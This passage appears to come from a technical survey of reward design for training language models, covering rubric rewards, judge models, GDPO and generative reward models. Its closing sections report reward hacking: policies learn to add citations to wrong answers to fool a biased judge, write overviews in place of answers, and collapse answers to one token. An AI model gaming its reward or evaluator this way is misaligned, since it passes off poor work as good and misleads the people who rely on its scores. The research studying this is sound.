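*BaseReward* (2025) reverses gating by using the reward model's score only when an answer does not exactly match the known one. A matching answer gets a reward of 1, and any other answer gets σ(s), the reward model's score s squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. In tests on models that take images and text, this hybrid beat the exact-match rule alone on all nine reported scores, by 0.6 to 7.6 points.

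The reward model can give credit to correct answers that an exact match rejects, and it can separate a nearly correct attempt from a hopeless one when every rollout has failed. However, the method is safe only if the scores are suitably scaled. In the four-rollout example, σ turns the wrong answers' scores of 10 and 4 into 0.99995 and 0.98. All four rewards are then almost equal, and GRPO gives advantages of about +0.58, +0.58, +0.57 and −1.73, so it reinforces the wrong answer that scored 10 about as strongly as the right ones.

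Scores centred nearer to zero would leave a useful gap between the rewards. If the wrong answers scored 0 and −2, for instance, their rewards would be 0.50 and 0.12. But a reward model trained on pairs has no natural zero, so the developer has to set and maintain that scale.

### Normalising each reward separately

In *GDPO*, NVIDIA researchers Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) identify another problem with summing rewards. They consider two rollouts, each scored on two right-or-wrong rewards, so each total is 0, 1 or 2. If the totals are 0 and 1, GRPO computes advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 (using the sample standard deviation). It computes the same advantages if the totals are 0 and 2, even though the better rollout then satisfies both requirements instead of one.

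Their method, group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation (GDPO), normalises each reward within the group before adding:

advantage of rollout i = w₁ · A₁(i) + w₂ · A₂(i) + …

Here A₁(i) is the rollout's ordinary GRPO advantage on the first reward alone, and w₁ is that reward's weight. A last step normalises the sums across the whole batch so the updates don't grow as the developer adds rewards. Before this step, with equal weights, a rollout that wins on one reward and ties on the other gets +0.71, and one that wins on both gets +1.41.

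*BalCapRL* (2026), on training models to caption images, proves a general version of the problem. GRPO treats two sets of component scores the same if their weighted sums are equal. A developer who really considers one point of clarity worth two points of brevity would want this. More often the weights are rough guesses, and then the discarded information about individual scores could be useful.

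GDPO does not recover all of that detail. Liu and colleagues give an example with three rollouts, where the first reward is 1, 1, 0 and the second is 0, 0, 1. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives no signal. They say GDPO would, but with equal weights every advantage is still zero, because the second reward is always 1 minus the first and the two sets of normalised scores cancel.

GDPO's separate normalisation removes the arbitrary difference in scale between the two rewards, but it doesn't settle which should take priority, so the developer still has to choose a sensible weight. In the four-rollout example, the checker's normalised scores are +1, +1, −1 and −1, and the reward model's are −1.18, +0.17, +1.52 and −0.51. Added with equal weights, they give −0.18, +1.17, +0.52 and −1.51. The wrong answer that the reward model prefers still scores higher than the first right answer. With a weight of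 0.3 on the reward model, the totals are +0.65, +1.05, −0.54 and −1.15, and both right answers score higher than both wrong ones.

Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on three tasks. In the first, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to call tools, using 4,000 examples. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the reward for the correctness of the call ranged from −3 to 3. Over five runs, GDPO achieved higher rewards than GRPO on both. GRPO without division by the standard deviation matched GDPO on correctness but failed to learn the format reliably.

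The second task rewarded correct mathematics and short answers. With GRPO, the correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps, while with GDPO it kept rising. Accuracy on AIME was up to 6.3% higher with GDPO than with GRPO for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and up to 2.3% higher for a 4-billion-parameter model. More answers also stayed short with GDPO. GDPO also did better on a coding task with three rewards. All three tasks used checked rewards, so the experiments don't show how GDPO handles noise from a reward model.

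That noise could be a serious problem, because normalisation makes a reward matter even when it hardly varies. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a paper on training caregiving assistants, describes a case where this is useful. If one rollout in ten commits a safety violation, its normalised safety score is −3 and the others' are +0.33, so the violation counts heavily even if other rewards have much larger ranges. But when a reward model scores ten answers almost identically, normalisation also amplifies those small differences, which may mean nothing. The paper also objects that GDPO treats safety as one reward among several, so high scores on the others can still outweigh a violation.

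### When weights don't set priorities

Liu and colleagues found that, even with GDPO, giving the more important goal a larger weight did not always make the policy prioritize it. If one reward was much easier to earn, the policy often concentrated on that one regardless of the weights. In their mathematics task, shortening an answer was easier than getting more problems right.

A likely reason is that every rollout may fail on a hard problem. The accuracy reward is then the same for all of them, so it cancels out whatever its weight, and the easier reward determines the update. A preference score added to a checker's result can determine the update in the same way, because the score differs between rollouts on nearly every prompt.

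To fix this, Liu and colleagues gate the easier reward, counting it only when the harder one reaches a threshold. A short answer, for example, earns credit for brevity only if it is also correct. Policies trained this way did better on the priority goal than policies trained with larger weights alone. The weights also had more predictable effects once the easier reward no longer dominated. These results support gating a preference score where a reliable checker exists, although Liu and colleagues tested gating on length, not preferences.

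### Reward specifications written for each prompt

Many open-ended requests are partly checkable. A user might ask for a persuasive letter of at most 200 words that mentions a refund. A program can count the words and find "refund", but it can't check whether the letter is persuasive. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, May 2026) scores responses to such requests in three ways and gives the formula.

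Before training, language models read each prompt and prepare a weighted rubric and a set of small programs for its exact requirements. The rubric and programs then stay fixed, so every rollout for that prompt faces the same criteria. During training, a judge model marks each criterion in the rubric as met, partly met or unmet, for 1, 0.5 or 0 points, and the weighted average is the rubric score s_r. (The next section explains how developers write and grade rubrics.) The judge also gives the whole answer a mark out of 10, which becomes the global score s_g after division by 10. The code score s_c is the share of programs that the answer passes. The reward is

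R = (s_r + s_c + α · s_g) / (2 + α)

or (s_r + α · s_g) / (1 + α) if the prompt has no exact requirements.

At α = 1, each of the three scores has a third of the weight, so a letter with a rubric score of 0.8, a code score of 0.5 and a global score of 0.6 gets 0.63. Weng and colleagues steadily lower α during reinforcement learning, which reduces the weight of the global score. They also don't divide by the standard deviation.

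The formula weights the exact requirements alongside the other measures, so high scores on those measures can make up for failing the requirements. At α = 1, a letter that fails every exact requirement but is otherwise perfect gets 0.67, while a letter that meets them all and scores 0.4 on each of the other two measures gets 0.60. This ranking is wrong if the word limit is absolute.

Weng and colleagues trained DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 model with different versions of the reward, keeping the prompts and training budget the same. For comparison, they also used Skywork, an existing reward model trained on preference pairs:

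| Reward | IFEval | WritingBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| Skywork reward model | 56.1 | 58.7 |
| Global score only | 64.6 | 53.2 |
| Rubric only | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and global score | 65.7 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, global score and code | 69.2 | 59.3 |

The average score including IFBench, another test of exact instructions, was 40.3 for the starting model, 44.2 with Skywork, 47.2 with the rubric alone, 47.8 with the rubric and global score, and 49.9 with all three components. The programs helped most on IFEval, adding 3.5 points, as expected, because IFEval tests the same kind of requirement.

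Skywork, the preference-trained reward model, did well at writing, the task for which a preference score seems best suited. It beat the global score by 5.5 points and came within 0.6 points of the full reward. But it lowered the score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows exact instructions. Weng and colleagues didn't test Skywork combined with the programs, which would have been the natural next step. The comparison also doesn't isolate the type of reward, because Skywork has 8 billion parameters, while the judge has 35 billion (about 3 billion used per token) and works from rubrics written by GPT-5.

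The same components complemented each other when Weng and colleagues used them to rank finished answers on RewardBench v2, a newer version of the test for reward models. The global score alone reached 80.0 and the rubric alone 77.0, but together they reached 84.7, and adding the programs raised this to 85.1. Skywork scored 84.1 on RewardBench v2 and was slightly ahead on another test, RM-Bench, by 92.8 to 91.1. The two rewards were almost equal at ranking, but training with them gave quite different results. Ivison and colleagues had found a similar gap in 2024, when a reward model that scored much higher on the original RewardBench produced a slightly worse policy.

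With the full reward, four policies from different developers improved their average scores across five benchmarks by 4.7 to 8.7 points. Most of those benchmarks use language models to judge writing or conversation, which may favour a policy trained on another language model's judgments. Weng and colleagues added a blind comparison by three non-experts, but describe it as only a small check. They also didn't test other schedules for α or find a way to handle sharp disagreements between the components. When the rubric and the global score conflict, the formula averages them, even if one is wrong.

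## 2025–2026: Judge models and written criteria for open-ended tasks

Researchers first used rubrics like Weng and colleagues' to evaluate finished models. In 2025 several groups began using them as training rewards, because people can list much of what good medical advice or a good cover letter should contain, even when there is no answer key.

### From criteria to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, worked out the method on medical and scientific questions. Before training, a strong language model reads each prompt together with a reference answer and writes at least seven criteria. It labels each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall, meaning a likely mistake to avoid. The developer then gives each label a weight. During training, a judge model reads the policy's answer and marks every criterion as met (1) or unmet (0). The reward is the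 share of the total weight that the answer earns:

r(x, y) = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here c₁ is the mark on the first criterion, w₁ is its weight, and k is the number of criteria. If there is only one criterion and a program checks it, the formula gives the ordinary RLVR reward.

One training question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram patient with severe metabolic acidosis (too much acid in the blood) should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 milliequivalents (mEq) but recommends only about 150, because correcting the acidosis too quickly is dangerous. Suppose answer A calculates the full dose and recommends giving all of it, while answer B recommends 150 mEq and explains why, but leaves out the calculation.

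| Criterion (shortened) | Label | Weight | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applies the formula for the full dose | Essential | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why the first dose is only a partial correction | Important | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Shows the steps leading to 780 mEq, before the adjusted dose | Important | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
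| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Notes that the blood values call for caution | Optional | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Mentions the risk of correcting too quickly | Pitfall | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward | | 5.3 in total | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Answer A recommends about five times the safe dose and still gets a reward of 0.45, because credit for the arithmetic partly makes up for the dangerous conclusion. The fourth criterion is also ambiguous for answer A, which shows the steps but never adjusts the dose. If the judge marks that criterion unmet, the reward falls to 0.32. GRPO would favour answer B in either case, but if every answer in the group recommended the full dose, it would reinforce the ones with the most complete arithmetic.

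Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric, with its labels, and having it give a single mark from 1 to 10. This avoids choosing numerical weights and lets the judge treat a dangerous dose as decisive. It did better overall than the weighted sum, but a developer can no longer tell which criteria produced a given mark.

### What the rubric adds to a judge

A judge model can also mark an answer without a rubric, so a useful test of rubrics compares the same judge with and without one. Gunjal and colleagues prepared about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts and trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model from Alibaba, with GRPO and 16 rollouts per prompt. The judge was OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini, which in the baseline gave each answer one overall mark from 1 to 10 without a rubric.

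The best rubric reward beat this baseline by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Both gains are relative, so a 31% gain would raise a score of 24 to about 31.

GPT-4o mini also scored the HealthBench answers in the final evaluation, so some of the larger gain may come from the policy learning what this judge rewards. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is more convincing because that benchmark uses a judge only when a program can't find the chosen option in the answer.

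The reference answers also account for part of the improvement. In a further experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others, which gave these scores:

| What the judge gives | Without a reference answer | With a reference answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One overall mark | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| A mark guided by a rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

In the bottom row, the model that wrote the rubric had the reference answer. A reference answer alone added 7.8 points, a rubric alone added 8.1, and the two together added 12. The difference between the first two is only 0.3 points, although Gunjal and colleagues describe even their weakest rubric reward as clearly better than an overall mark with a reference answer. These results suggest that a rubric can roughly replace a missing reference answer and still helps somewhat when there is one. Supervised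 fine-tuning on the expert answers reached only 20.4%.

Gunjal and colleagues measured how often judge models of different sizes scored a clinician-approved answer above a deliberately altered version of it. Giving the judges a rubric raised accuracy at every size, and the smallest judges gained the most. The policies trained with these judges also differed less, scoring between 0.250 and 0.279 with rubrics and between 0.220 and 0.254 without. Using a smaller judge saves compute, since the judge has to read every rollout.

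### Who should write the criteria

Criteria need to fit the prompt. When Gunjal and colleagues used one generic list for every question, with items such as being concise and containing correct information, the policy did worse than with rubrics written for each question. A generic list can't include the facts a particular answer needs or the mistakes it is likely to contain.

Whether humans wrote the rubrics mattered less. Policies trained on physicians' rubrics scored 34.8% on the held-out HealthBench prompts, against 35.9% for policies trained on rubrics that a language model wrote with access to reference answers. Rubrics that six different language models wrote without reference answers led to scores between 31.1% and 34.2%. The expert knowledge in these rubrics seems to come mainly from the reference answers, so a field without good references would probably still need experts.

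The weights mattered little. Removing the labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it unchanged. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. These differences may be partly noise, because what looks like the same full setup scored 35.9% in the earlier comparison. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that language models are poor at predicting which mistakes a policy will make, so the pitfalls they write are too vague to help.

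One remedy is to show the rubric writer real mistakes. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) had four Qwen models of different sizes answer each instruction. A larger Qwen model then listed the ways an answer could fail and turned them into yes-or-no questions, each with an importance from 0 to 100. Policies trained on these checklists beat those trained on checklists written from the instruction alone by 1.7 points on IFEval and 2.5 on FollowBench, another test of following detailed instructions. The two groups did equally well on a third test.

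The checklists still left gaps. In early runs, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself, so Viswanathan and colleagues added one requirement to every list, that the response address the request directly and in a suitable tone. (The section "How judged rewards fail, and how much error training tolerates" covers this kind of gaming.)

A fixed rubric may also stop being useful as the policy improves and makes different mistakes. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of training methods, some newer methods train the rubric writer too. EvoRubrics trains it jointly with the policy, while Rubric ARM and Rubric Arrow alternate between training the rubric writer and training the judge.

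### Checklists against reward models

Viswanathan and colleagues also ran the most direct test of rubrics against reward models. They used 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote two answers to each instruction. The judge model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then marked each answer from 0 to 100 on every checklist item, and the team averaged 25 marks per item to reduce noise. If a program could test an item exactly, such as whether a keyword appears, they averaged the program's result, 0 or 100, with the judge model's mark. Each answer's score was the weighted average over the items.

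The team kept the 40% of pairs whose scores differed most on at least one checklist item, labelled the higher-scoring answer as chosen, and trained the policy with DPO. They call this reinforcement learning from checklist feedback, but with DPO, the experiment tests checklists as a way to label preference pairs, and only indirectly as a reward for reinforcement learning.

For comparison, they labelled pairs with two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and with the same 72-billion-parameter judge giving one overall mark:

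| Who chose the better answer | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork (27B) | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM (8B) | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Judge, one overall mark | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Judge with checklist and programs | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

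The first three benchmarks test whether an answer follows explicit requirements, and the last two compare general chat answers. The checklist was the only method that improved all five scores, but Skywork did slightly better on Arena-Hard and much better on AlpacaEval, where it still led 41.5 to 37.1 after an adjustment for answer length. The paper's title is therefore too broad, since checklists were better for following instructions but a good reward model was better for the qualities that make people or judges prefer one chat answer to another. Weng and colleagues later found a similar split between Skywork and rubrics.

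The same judge made the policy worse on all five benchmarks when it gave only an overall mark, so the judge's size doesn't explain the checklist's advantage. One training example, an instruction to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish, suggests why the checklist helped. The judge gave an overall mark of 100 to both a correct translation and a string of broken text in several languages, but gave them 95.2 and 0 when it used the checklist. Skywork told those two apart, but it scored two acceptable sentences using the word "dense" at 33.1 and 8.0. The checklist judge gave those sentences 97.3 and 96.6, so a preference label based on Skywork's gap would teach the policy little.

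Programs can also score bad answers too highly. One gave the broken text full marks because it was in Spanish, and averaging that score with the judge's gave the answer partial credit. On FollowBench, programs alone reached 73.6, the judge alone 73.8, and the two together 75.3.

The order was reversed on RewardBench, where Skywork scored 98.1 on reasoning and 93.0 on safety, against 88.5 and 71.4 for the checklists. This fits the gap that Ivison et al. and Weng et al. found between how well a reward signal ranks answers and how well it trains a policy. The low safety score is also a reason for caution, and Viswanathan et al. don't propose checklists as a replacement for safety training.

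Marking all the answers took about four days on eight high-end GPUs, compared with about three hours for the DPO training itself. Averaging five marks instead of 25 cut the marking time by more than half, though the gains on FollowBench became less consistent.

### Training the judge

The judges described so far were general-purpose language models following a prompt, but a developer can also train a model specifically for grading. The result is a generative reward model, which writes its scores in text that a program then reads. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from a scalar reward model and from a semi-scalar one, which writes a critique but produces its score from a separate output.

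DeepSeek-GRM, a judge model from DeepSeek and Tsinghua University, takes a prompt and its candidate answers, writes principles to judge by, critiques the answers against them, and gives each a whole-number mark from 1 to 10. The team first fine-tuned it on judgments that agreed with known labels. They then trained it with GRPO, treating each judgment as a rollout. This was in effect RLVR, with preference data supplying the correct answers. The reward was 1 if the highest mark went to the answer that the labels preferred, and −1 otherwise, including for ties.

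The judge writes new reasoning each time it scores an answer, so its scores can vary, and the team adds up the scores from several runs. Two answers that both get 7 in one run are tied, but over three runs one might get 7, 8 and 6 (21 in total) and the other 7, 8 and 8 (23). A scalar model gives an answer the same score every time, so running it again adds no information.

The comparison with a scalar model is unusually fair, because both started from Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and used the same data as far as the formats allowed:

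| Grader | RewardBench | PPE preference | PPE correctness | RMB | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scalar reward model | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one judgment | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgments | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.0 | 71.0 |
| The same, after filtering | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

PPE and RMB also test whether a model can pick the better answer. With one judgment, the generative model was only 1.3 points ahead of the scalar model on average. It was far better on RMB, but the scalar model scored higher on both PPE tests, including the one on tasks with verifiable answers, and stayed ahead there even when the generative model made 32 judgments. Writing out its reasoning did not make this judge better than the scalar model at recognising correct answers.

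The principles added 2.4 points to the average, which was 67.5 without them. Filtering added nearly two more points. The filter was itself a scalar reward model, trained to predict which of the 32 judgments were sound, and the team kept the half it rated highest.

Liu, Wang and colleagues left training a policy with DeepSeek-GRM to future work. Its average scores alone are weak evidence that it would make a better reward, because these tests are poor predictors of a policy's quality.

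In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues at Huawei (2026) trained a policy with their judge on questions about images, where part of an answer is often checkable. If a criterion concerns the time shown on a clock, for example, a language model extracts the stated time from the answer and a program compares it with the known one. A judge scores the other criteria 0, 0.5 or 1. The extractor isn't given the correct value, so it can't copy it, and the judge works without the image so that it can't fill in facts missing from the answer.

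The same language model does both jobs. To train it, Yu and colleagues had several leading models mark sampled answers and used the median mark on each criterion as the label. They rewarded the judge for correctly formatted output and for matching the extracted values and marks, but not for its written reasoning. On held-out examples, it reached 95.0% accuracy per criterion, though this may mainly measure agreement with the models that supplied the labels.

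Yu and colleagues also changed how marks become a reward. An answer gets zero if it fails any essential criterion, or if it only partly satisfies two or more. In the bicarbonate example, this rule would give zero to answer A for its dangerous recommendation, and also to answer B, because the rubric writer had marked the formula as essential too. Errors in the labels do more harm under a strict rule.

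A second change can interact badly with the first. Within each group of rollouts, the method stretches the scores on each criterion to magnify small differences. If three answers score 0.92, 0.95 and 0.99 and all pass the criterion's threshold, their scores become 0.50, 0.71 and 1. The first two answers then count as only partly satisfying the criterion. If the same happens on a second essential criterion, an answer that originally scored 0.95 on both gets no reward.

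Training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with rubric rewards still produced a higher average over 15 benchmarks than RLVR on each of three training sets, by 1.3, 1.7 and 0.8 points. Yu and colleagues used the same benchmarks to choose the best version from each run. This probably inflates both methods' averages, so the differences between them are more trustworthy than the averages themselves.

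### A reward model, a checker and a judge on the same problems

In *RLLM*, Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues at Meta tested all three kinds of grader in one setting. They trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model separately on two sets of 3,000 mathematics problems. A program could compare the answers in one set with a reference, but it couldn't reliably match those in the other, such as complicated expressions.

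To build the judge, they sampled answers from this policy and had a larger model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, mark them right or wrong. They then trained Qwen3-32B with GRPO to reach the same verdicts after writing out its reasoning. The policy's average on five mathematics competitions was 35.2% before training and changed as follows:

| Source of the reward | Sees the reference answer | Easily checked problems | Hard-to-check problems |
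| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork reward model (8B) | No | 37.3% | 36.0% |
| Rule-based checker | Yes | 39.6% | 35.7% |
| Trained judge (32B) | No | 41.2% | 43.4% |
| Trained judge (32B) | Yes | 40.9% | 43.2% |

On easily checked problems, the judge was only 1.3 to 1.6 points better than the checker and cost much more. On the harder set, the checker hardly improved the policy, while the judge added about eight points. A developer could therefore keep the checker for problems it handles well and still gain from using a judge on the rest.

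The judge's margin over the reward model is harder to interpret because the judge has four times as many parameters. Whitehouse and colleagues also prompted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to act as a judge, which is a closer match because Skywork's reward model is built on the same Llama model. The policy reached 35.7% with the prompted judge and 36.0% with the reward model, so producing text gave no advantage there. But Qwen3-1.7B, which had been through reasoning training, raised its own score to 38.8% by judging its own answers. The judge's ability to reason about mathematics seems to be what matters.

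Training the judge helped only when the judge was stronger than the policy. Training raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy at spotting correct answers from 70.3% to 81.1%, but Qwen3-1.7B's only from 56.6% to 56.9%, and the policy trained with the smaller judge did worse than one trained with its untrained version. The source of the answers used to train the judge also mattered. When Whitehouse and colleagues trained judges on answers from other models, the judges improved on their own test data, but the gain did not carry over to the policy.

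Giving the trained judge the reference answer raised its accuracy to 92%, but the table shows no benefit for the policy. This is encouraging for problems without known answers, although the result comes from one small policy and a few thousand problems.

### Judge models in released models

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* gives two examples of rubrics in open models. Kimi K2, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, uses explicit criteria for success and tool use when generating training data and when optimising the policy. Baichuan-M2, a successor to the medical model Baichuan-M1, talks with a simulated patient over several turns, and a rubric generator supplies criteria for judging its replies. The simulation lets the reward cover whether the model asks the right questions, which a single exchange would not show.

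DeepSeek gives the most explicit account of its own change. According to the DeepSeek-V4 technical report (DeepSeek, 2026), it still uses rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, it says it no longer uses scalar reward models, which developers have traditionally trained on many human labels. Instead, it prepares reinforcement learning data with rubrics and scores the rollouts with a generative reward model.

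The policy itself acts as this judge, and DeepSeek uses reinforcement learning to train it to judge as well as to answer. DeepSeek-V3 had already assessed its own answers by vote, but DeepSeek made judging ability a training goal for V4. According to DeepSeek, the model uses its reasoning ability when grading, which makes the scores robust and means that a small, varied set of human annotations is enough.

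DeepSeek did this while training specialist models for separate fields, which it then merged by distillation. Much of that pipeline came from DeepSeek-V3.2. The report doesn't state how many annotations DeepSeek used, how accurate the judge was, or how the policy would have done with a scalar reward model. It therefore documents a large developer's choice but doesn't show that the choice improved the model.

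Whitehouse and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter model gained almost nothing from training on its own answers, which gives some reason for caution about using one network as both policy and judge. This may not apply to DeepSeek-V4, whose larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters and can presumably recognise far more of its own mistakes. A developer could settle the question by training the same policy twice, once with its own judgments and once with those of an equally strong separate judge, but DeepSeek reports no such test.

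### Where preferences remain

These methods rely less on preference data, but most still use comparisons somewhere. DeepSeek-GRM was trained on preference datasets. Viswanathan and colleagues turned their checklist scores into preference pairs for DPO. Yu and colleagues mention recent work that derives the criteria themselves from pairwise comparisons, so that a rubric describes what annotators' choices have in common.

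For open-ended prompts, a judge model can compare the answers itself. Whitehouse and colleagues switched to pairwise comparison for these prompts because chat answers have no strict standard of correctness and are easier to judge side by side. The judge compares each rollout with every other one and gives both a mark from 0 to 10. It judges each pair in both orders, because judges tend to favour one position. A rollout's reward is its average mark over all its comparisons. Eight rollouts require 56 judgments, while comparing one randomly chosen rollout with the other seven takes 14.

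In this test, Qwen3-1.7B again judged its own answers, without any training as a judge, on 1,000 WildChat prompts. When the policy wrote out its reasoning before answering, its win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 39.2% to 49.2%. Training against Skywork's reward model brought it to 47.2%. On creative writing, another reward model, Athene, scored 15.8% against the judge's 14.7%, a difference within the margin of error. Preference-trained reward models were most competitive on the kind of task for which OpenAI first adopted them.

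Contractors made the comparisons for InstructGPT, but here a language model makes them. It relies on what it learned in training, some of which used human preferences, so the human influence is harder to trace, though not necessarily weaker.

### A replacement, or another kind of reward model?

The judge is arguably a replacement for the scalar reward model because it works differently. A developer can change what the judge rewards by editing a sentence, whereas a scalar reward model would need new labels and retraining. A rubric score of 0 means that the answer met none of the criteria, but a Bradley–Terry score of 0 has no fixed meaning. Gunjal and colleagues' method also needs no preference pairs once there are reference answers. Whitehouse and colleagues present training with a judge as a third approach beside RLHF and RLVR, and DeepSeek presents its judge as a substitute for RLHF's scalar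 models.

Others see judge models as a new form of reward model. Liu, Wang and colleagues class both scalar and generative designs as reward models, as the name "generative reward model" implies. Even Whitehouse and colleagues keep the standard objective and change only where the reward comes from. DeepSeek's report is not entirely consistent, since its introduction still describes specialists guided by "reward models tailored to specific success criteria".

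The disagreement is partly about words, but the second view is stronger for predicting how training can go wrong, because the judge's role matters more for this than its design. Like a scalar reward model, the judge is a learned proxy, so there is no reason to assume that written reasoning protects it from overoptimisation.

The designs differ in who decides what a good answer is. DeepSeek-GRM was trained to agree with preference labels, so it is close to a reward model with written explanations. A rubric drawn from a reference answer departs further from a reward model, because a language model lists the criteria using an expert's solution, and no one compares two answers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, adds that they complement checked rewards as well as extending reinforcement learning to tasks without them. In mathematics, for example, a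 rubric can penalise a faulty step in a solution with the right final answer. Neither a checker of final answers nor a single preference score would identify that step.

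## How judged rewards fail, and how much error training tolerates

DeepSeek kept reward models out of R1's reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them. By 2026, several groups had shown that policies can exploit judges and rubrics too. Other experiments found that a policy can learn well from a judge that is often wrong. These findings are compatible because the harm depends less on how many mistakes a judge makes than on whether the policy can learn to cause them.

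### Random and systematic error

Suppose a judge should give right answers 1 and wrong answers 0, but flips each mark at random with probability e. A right answer then earns 1 − e on average, and a wrong one earns e. The average gap between them is

(1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e

If e is 0.2, the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.6. Some updates will reinforce wrong answers, but over many rollouts the policy still shifts towards right ones. The gap disappears only at e = 0.5, when the judge is no better than chance. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) summarises an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, who randomly corrupted the results of unit tests for code. With error rates of up to 20%, the policy's average score stayed within about one point of the score of a policy trained on correct results.

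A different judge might mark every right answer correctly but pass any wrong answer that includes a citation. If 10% of the policy's wrong answers include one at first, this judge makes fewer mistakes than the random one. But the policy earns a reward whenever it adds a citation to a wrong answer, so it learns to add them, and the judge may eventually pass nearly every wrong answer. More rollouts don't help, because the errors all reward the same behaviour. Testing the judge on answers written before training would be misleading, since it would be wrong on at most 10% of them.

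### Twelve imperfect judges

Plesner and colleagues tested how good a rubric judge has to be. They screened 52 existing models, chose 12 of varying quality as judges, and trained policies with them, relying on the judges' natural mistakes instead of injecting errors as before. The policies were Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The tasks came from HealthBench and, for the largest policy only, from PRBench, a benchmark of legal and financial questions with expert rubrics.

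Three leading models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) provided the reference verdicts for testing the judges and also scored the finished policies. They agreed with one another on 84% to 91% of criteria. On hard HealthBench tasks, the 12 judges disagreed with these three models on 15% to 48% of criteria. The table gives agreement as an F1 score, which is high only if the references confirm most of a judge's "met" verdicts and the judge finds most of the criteria that the references marked "met".

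| Judge used in training | Agreement (F1) | 8B policy | 4B policy | 1.7B policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained) | | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

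Agreement with the references predicted the ranking poorly. The smaller Gemma model agreed with them less often than the larger one but trained equally good policies. Qwen3 Next 80B agreed 13 points less often than GPT-OSS-20B, yet the 8-billion-parameter policy did about as well when trained with either.

Two judges failed badly. LFM2's verdicts were close to random, and training with it shrank the smallest policy's answers from about 800 tokens to one. With Qwen3 8B as the judge, every policy ended below its untrained score despite reasonable agreement, and Plesner and colleagues could not explain why. Self-judging can't be the whole explanation, because only the largest policy was the same model as the judge.

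The gains were also smaller on a mixed HealthBench set that included easier tasks. The 4-billion-parameter policy scored 0.38 before training and at most 0.41 afterwards, and training with GPT-OSS-20B lowered its score to 0.36.

Still, a good cheap judge was enough for the 8-billion-parameter policy. Gemma 4 26B cost $0.45 per 1,000 tasks, against $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6 checking one criterion at a time. Averaged over the medical, legal and financial tasks, training with Gemma produced 95% of the improvement achieved with the best judge in each comparison. However, Plesner and colleagues picked Gemma after seeing the results. They also never trained a policy with one of the expensive reference models, so the comparison doesn't show that Gemma matches them.

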